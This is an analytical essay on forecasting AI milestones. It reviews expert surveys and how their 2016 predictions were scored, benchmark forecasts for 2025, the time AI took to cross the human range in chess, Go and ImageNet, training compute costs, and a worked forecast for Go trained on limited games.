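*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in mid-2016 about when each of 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) repeated the questions with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In 2023, each task drew about 250 estimates.

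Most of these milestones specify only how well the program must perform, but five also limit what it may learn from. The table quotes those limits and gives the date by which the 2016 respondents, taken together, thought each milestone had an even chance of being met.

| Milestone | Limit | 2016 median | Closest result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top professionals at Go | "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played" | early 2034 | Apparently unmet. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games |
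| Beat novices on half of Atari games | "after only 20 minutes of training play time" | early 2023 | Not shown. EfficientZero beat a professional tester on about half of 26 games after two hours |
| Match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game | "after playing the game less than 10 minutes of game time" | late 2028 | Partly met. GPT-6 solved the unfamiliar small games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Recognise a new object as well as a typical person | "see only one labeled image of a new object" | late 2025 | Met for faces. Not clearly tested for objects in general |
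| Translate a newly discovered language | "using a single other document in both languages" | early 2033 | Not shown |

The Atari milestone may be closer than EfficientZero's result suggests. EfficientZero had six times the practice the milestone permits, but it was compared with a professional tester, and the novice in the milestone would be easier to beat. According to the survey question on Go, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. In 2023, the respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years, and the Go milestone fell just inside that limit.

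The answers depend on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents estimated when a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and the other half estimated its chance of being reached within fixed numbers of years. The two versions should agree, but the fixed-years version produced later forecasts overall. In 2016, the median respondent in the first group expected a 50% chance of an AI-written top-40 song within ten years, while the second group put that chance at 27.5%.

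Forecasts also shifted from survey to survey. The dates for 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, but the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks compared with 2016 had moved later. One critic noted that ChatGPT reached, within months, several milestones that the 2022 respondents had put about five years away.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In February 2023 a researcher checked the 32 forecasts against what AI developers had publicly achieved. He judged that developers had reached ten of the milestones, while the respondents' probabilities implied about nine.

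He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The respondents got 0.21. They would have got 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had divided every waiting time by 1.5, so they had judged the overall pace fairly well.

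The respondents seem to have had some sense of which milestones would come first, but it gained them almost nothing over giving every milestone the same chance. A forecast of 28%, their own average, for all 32 milestones would have scored 0.22. To test the order, the scorer shuffled the respondents' forecasts among the milestones and got 0.31, but he shuffled only once. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The respondents' gain was small partly because the scorer rounded most of their probabilities down. He entered 24 of the forecasts as 10%, and six of those milestones happened.

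The scorer listed several weaknesses of his own:

- Laboratories may have reached milestones without announcing them, so ten could be too few. His 90% interval for the true number was 7 to 15.
- Only eight forecasts gave a milestone an even chance or better by then, too few to check calibration.
- Many of the judgements were subjective. When he changed his mind about two of them, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21.
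- Accuracy over six years may say little about accuracy over thirty.

One disputed judgement was about whether a milestone limits the data used in training. The milestone, on writing Python code, says that the system "is given only" a specification and some examples of sorting, but language models had been trained on many sorting programs. The scorer counted the milestone as met, taking the limit to cover only what the system sees when it does the task. If the limit also covered training, the milestone would not have been met.

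He counted all five milestones in the table above as unmet. Progress had been faster than the respondents expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. Their forecast for mathematics has since turned out to be much further off. In 2016, their median forecast for AI that routinely and autonomously finds and proves theorems fit for top journals was 43 years, or about 2059. By late 2026 AI systems had proved long-standing conjectures, so that date looks decades too late, although nobody has settled what counts as "routinely".

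### One year ahead

Forecasts are more accurate over shorter periods and on benchmarks that already have a trend. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in an AI Digest survey. RE-Bench, which covers open-ended machine learning problems, sets human experts' performance at 1. Scores on the other benchmarks are percentages.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
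|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four percentage scales, the forecasts missed by 10 points on average, while predicting no change would have missed by 30. The worst miss was on Cybench, where Epoch AI found that some forecasters reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in scores, and others expected developers not to publish high scores. The same forecasters did worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

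### How long does AI take to cross the human range?

Another way to forecast a milestone is to note when programs pass beginners and look at how long earlier programs then took to pass experts. AI Impacts found that image classifiers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person on ImageNet, and three more to reach that of a trained person. It also studied chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020) and draughts (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). Grace (2020) used the same approach for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, as did Korzekwa (2020) for StarCraft.

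| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top or trained human |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) |
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| Draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years (1956–1994) |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 21 years (1998–2018) |

Medical imaging doesn't fit the pattern, because early programs were already close to expert level. Johnson found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that the first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases with a specificity of 83.5%. Ophthalmologists averaged 82% and 95% on the same measures. Johnson says it took about ten years to get from that program to expert level, but the dates on the same page, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart.

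Each duration depends on which start and end points are chosen. The chess figure runs until the highest-rated program (2,902) passed the highest-rated person (2,851). Ending it with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years. The StarCraft figure ends with a win over a strong professional who finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa notes that the comparison changes if the program may give commands faster than a person can. For ImageNet, the lower bar is the median of five acquaintances, and the 14 years start in 1998, more than a decade before the test existed.

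A forecast also depends on which people the AI is compared with. The Go figure covers everyone from a beginner to a world champion. A participant in one online discussion guessed that if everybody trained hard, the best player would be about ten stones (Go's handicap unit) stronger than a weak one, and that each stone was worth one doubling of the network's size. Ten doublings are a thousandfold increase. If the cost of computation fell 2.5-fold a year, as estimated for image classification, a fixed budget would cover that increase in seven or eight years, and a growing budget would cover it sooner.

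That calculation may explain why ImageNet took three years and chess 49. The computation used for the best ImageNet result rose about 190-fold in under three years, from AlexNet to the networks that matched the trained annotator, because developers were willing to spend more. A crossing time in years is hard to apply to a new task without knowing how fast spending on that task will grow.

### Did cheap milestones wait for ideas or for hardware?

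The next table compares training compute for milestones from 1959 to 2019. Epoch AI publishes estimates for many of them, but not for DeepFace or Deep Blue. The DeepFace figure comes from counting the operations in its layers. Costs are in 2020 dollars and come from separate published estimates of the price of computation at the time.

| Milestone | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at the time |
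|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program learns to beat its author at draughts | 1959 | 4 × 10⁸ | – |
| TD-Gammon plays strong backgammon | 1992 | 2 × 10¹³ | – |
| Deep Blue beats the chess champion | 1997 | no estimate | – |
| Networks beat the average person at reading traffic signs | 2011 | 10¹⁵ | 2 cents |
| AlexNet beats untrained people on ImageNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | $9 |
| DQN beats a skilled player at some Atari games | 2013 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5 cents |
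| DeepFace approaches people on LFW | 2014 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | $16 |
| Six networks match a trained annotator on ImageNet | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | $900–8,000 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $14,000 |
| Google's program matches ophthalmologists | 2016 | 4 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | $25–60 |
| Libratus beats professionals at two-player poker | 2017 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $6,300 |
| AlphaGo Zero beats earlier versions of AlphaGo | 2017 | 3 × 10²³ | $1.5 million |
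| OpenAI Five beats the Dota 2 champions | 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | $200,000 |

These figures cover only the final training run, and some published estimates omit part of it. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, at 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Another estimate is over 300 times higher, at 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The lower estimate probably omits the self-play games, which made up nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's computation.

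One explanation for the dates is that nobody reached the cheap milestones until somebody had the right idea or took an interest. Prices support this, since AlexNet's final run would have cost only about $9,000 even if computation had been a thousand times more expensive in 2012. The timing supports it too. The traffic-sign networks and the ImageNet ensemble came less than four years apart, although their compute differed by a factor of 90,000. If each had appeared only when its computation became affordable, and FLOP per dollar had doubled every two years, about 33 years would have separated them. A shared cause, such as researchers learning how to train deep networks on graphics chips, fits the dates much better.

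The rival explanation is that these milestones could not be reached until hardware was affordable and large datasets were available. This explanation is stronger than it looks from prices alone, because researchers need to run many experiments and can't wait years for each. DeepFace's network trained in three days. On hardware a hundred times slower, each run would have taken ten months, and the group reports at least fifteen runs. Data mattered as well, since AlexNet appeared little more than three years after ImageNet's release. The researchers surveyed in 2023 also tended to favor this explanation. When asked how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of various inputs, they gave the largest figure for the falling cost of computing. However, many answered exactly 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

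In speech recognition, IBM cut its error by nearly a third between 2015 and 2017 with about the same amount of training speech, so the improvement depended on better methods. In chess, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of the program Stockfish about a decade apart at different thinking times. Faster hardware accounted for 30 to 50% of the gain in rating and better software for the rest.

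Neither explanation covers every row. Money can't have been the obstacle where a final run cost a few thousand dollars or less, although slow experiments and missing data may have been. Money was clearly the obstacle for AlphaGo Zero, whose run would have cost $1.5 billion at a thousand times the price. The price of a milestone's computation is therefore most useful for forecasting when it is high, because a hardware trend can then give the earliest year somebody could afford it. Once the price is a few thousand dollars, the trend can't date the milestone, and the forecast depends on data, methods and whether anybody is working on the problem.

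### Objections to reasoning from past costs

Nearly all the systems in such tables succeeded. Epoch AI calls a model notable if, for example, it set a record, drew many citations or cost over a million dollars, so an expensive failure can qualify but a cheap one almost never will. Failures are also left out of comparisons when their makers decline to be tested. When researchers in London invited the makers of 25 eligible retina-grading programs to a test on 1.2 million images, eight agreed. Even so, a success shows what was enough for one group with one method, which is all that an upper limit requires. The costs of some failures are also known. DeepNash cost millions of dollars and fell short of the best Stratego players, and a later effort succeeded for far less money.

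The first success is seldom the cheapest, as Ataraxos showed in Stratego. But somebody has to pay the first-time cost before the cheaper version exists, so that cost is the right one for forecasting when a milestone will first be reached. It is a mistake to treat it as a minimum and conclude that the milestone is out of reach for anyone with a smaller budget.

Thresholds are harder to defend because the date of human-level performance depends on which one is chosen. Face verification reached human level in 2014 if the threshold is 97.53% and later if it is 99.20%, and the date for chess shifts by nine years depending on the definition. Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by predicting the score at a fixed date, as the 2025 survey did, instead of when a given score will be reached. An arbitrary threshold also does little harm if everyone agrees on it beforehand, because they can still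 tell who was right.

Passing a narrow test may be weak evidence of wider ability, or even of performance at the same job elsewhere. Retinal Physician describes a system in Thailand that matched specialists but rejected 8 to 39% of images as too poor to grade. General-purpose models are a partial exception. Epoch AI finds that their scores on mathematics and computer use rise together with their scores on coding and security, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them all. DeepFace's score was not accompanied by related scores on other tasks. Even so, the forecasters who came close on benchmarks were wrong by a factor of two on revenue.

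### A worked forecast: Go with no more games than a person plays

The Go milestone is a good test of cost evidence, because its limit is on practice and not on money.

1. Settle the wording. The survey doesn't say whether studying other people's games counts, or whether a game that the program plays out in its search does. Suppose the limit is 50,000 complete games, played or studied, with unlimited thinking about each, and that the program must win a match against a top-ranked player.

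2. Measure the gap in the scarce resource. AlphaGo Zero took about 2.5 million games to overtake the version that beat Lee Sedol, so the gap is 50-fold. On Atari, the practice needed for a given score fell about 500-fold in six years. At that rate a 50-fold gap would have closed in just under four years, by 2021. No published program appears to have closed it, so either the Atari rate doesn't carry over to Go or hardly anyone has tried.

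3. Price the attempt. A program might make up for having a fiftieth of the games by searching 50 times as hard in each. If that worked, the total computation would match that of the 2.5 million games, or about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP with the smaller network AlphaGo Zero used in that run. At $2 per chip-hour this comes to about $30,000. If final runs make up 10 to 23% of the computing budget, as they did at three AI companies, the experiments bring it to between $130,000 and $300,000. Four engineers for a year add $600,000. The first-time cost is then less than $1 million, which many laboratories could afford.

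4. Separate feasibility from the date. The survey asks only whether a leading laboratory could do it within a year. Since money isn't the obstacle, the answer depends on whether trading search for games works, and nobody has shown that it does. Suppose the chance is 40%. A forecast of when it will happen also needs the chance that somebody tries. If that is 15% a year, there is a 68% chance of a serious attempt by the end of 2033, and a 27% chance of success. If better methods raise the 40% to 70%, the result is 48%. All of these probabilities are guesses, but each is open to challenge separately, which a bare date is not.

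5. Compare the result with other forecasts. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that the milestone would be feasible by about 2033. They were answering the easier question, so a lower figure for the event itself is consistent with theirs. All five of the survey's resource-limited milestones were still unmet in early 2023, which argues against going much higher. Cheaper engineering argues the other way, because AI agents that can run the experiments make an attempt more likely.

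6. Look for a cheap experiment that would change the forecast. Training the same network on just 50,000 games, with AlphaGo Zero's usual amount of search, would take about $600 of computation. Repeating the run with 2, 4 and 8 times the search would show whether extra thinking makes up for missing games, at a total cost of about $9,000.
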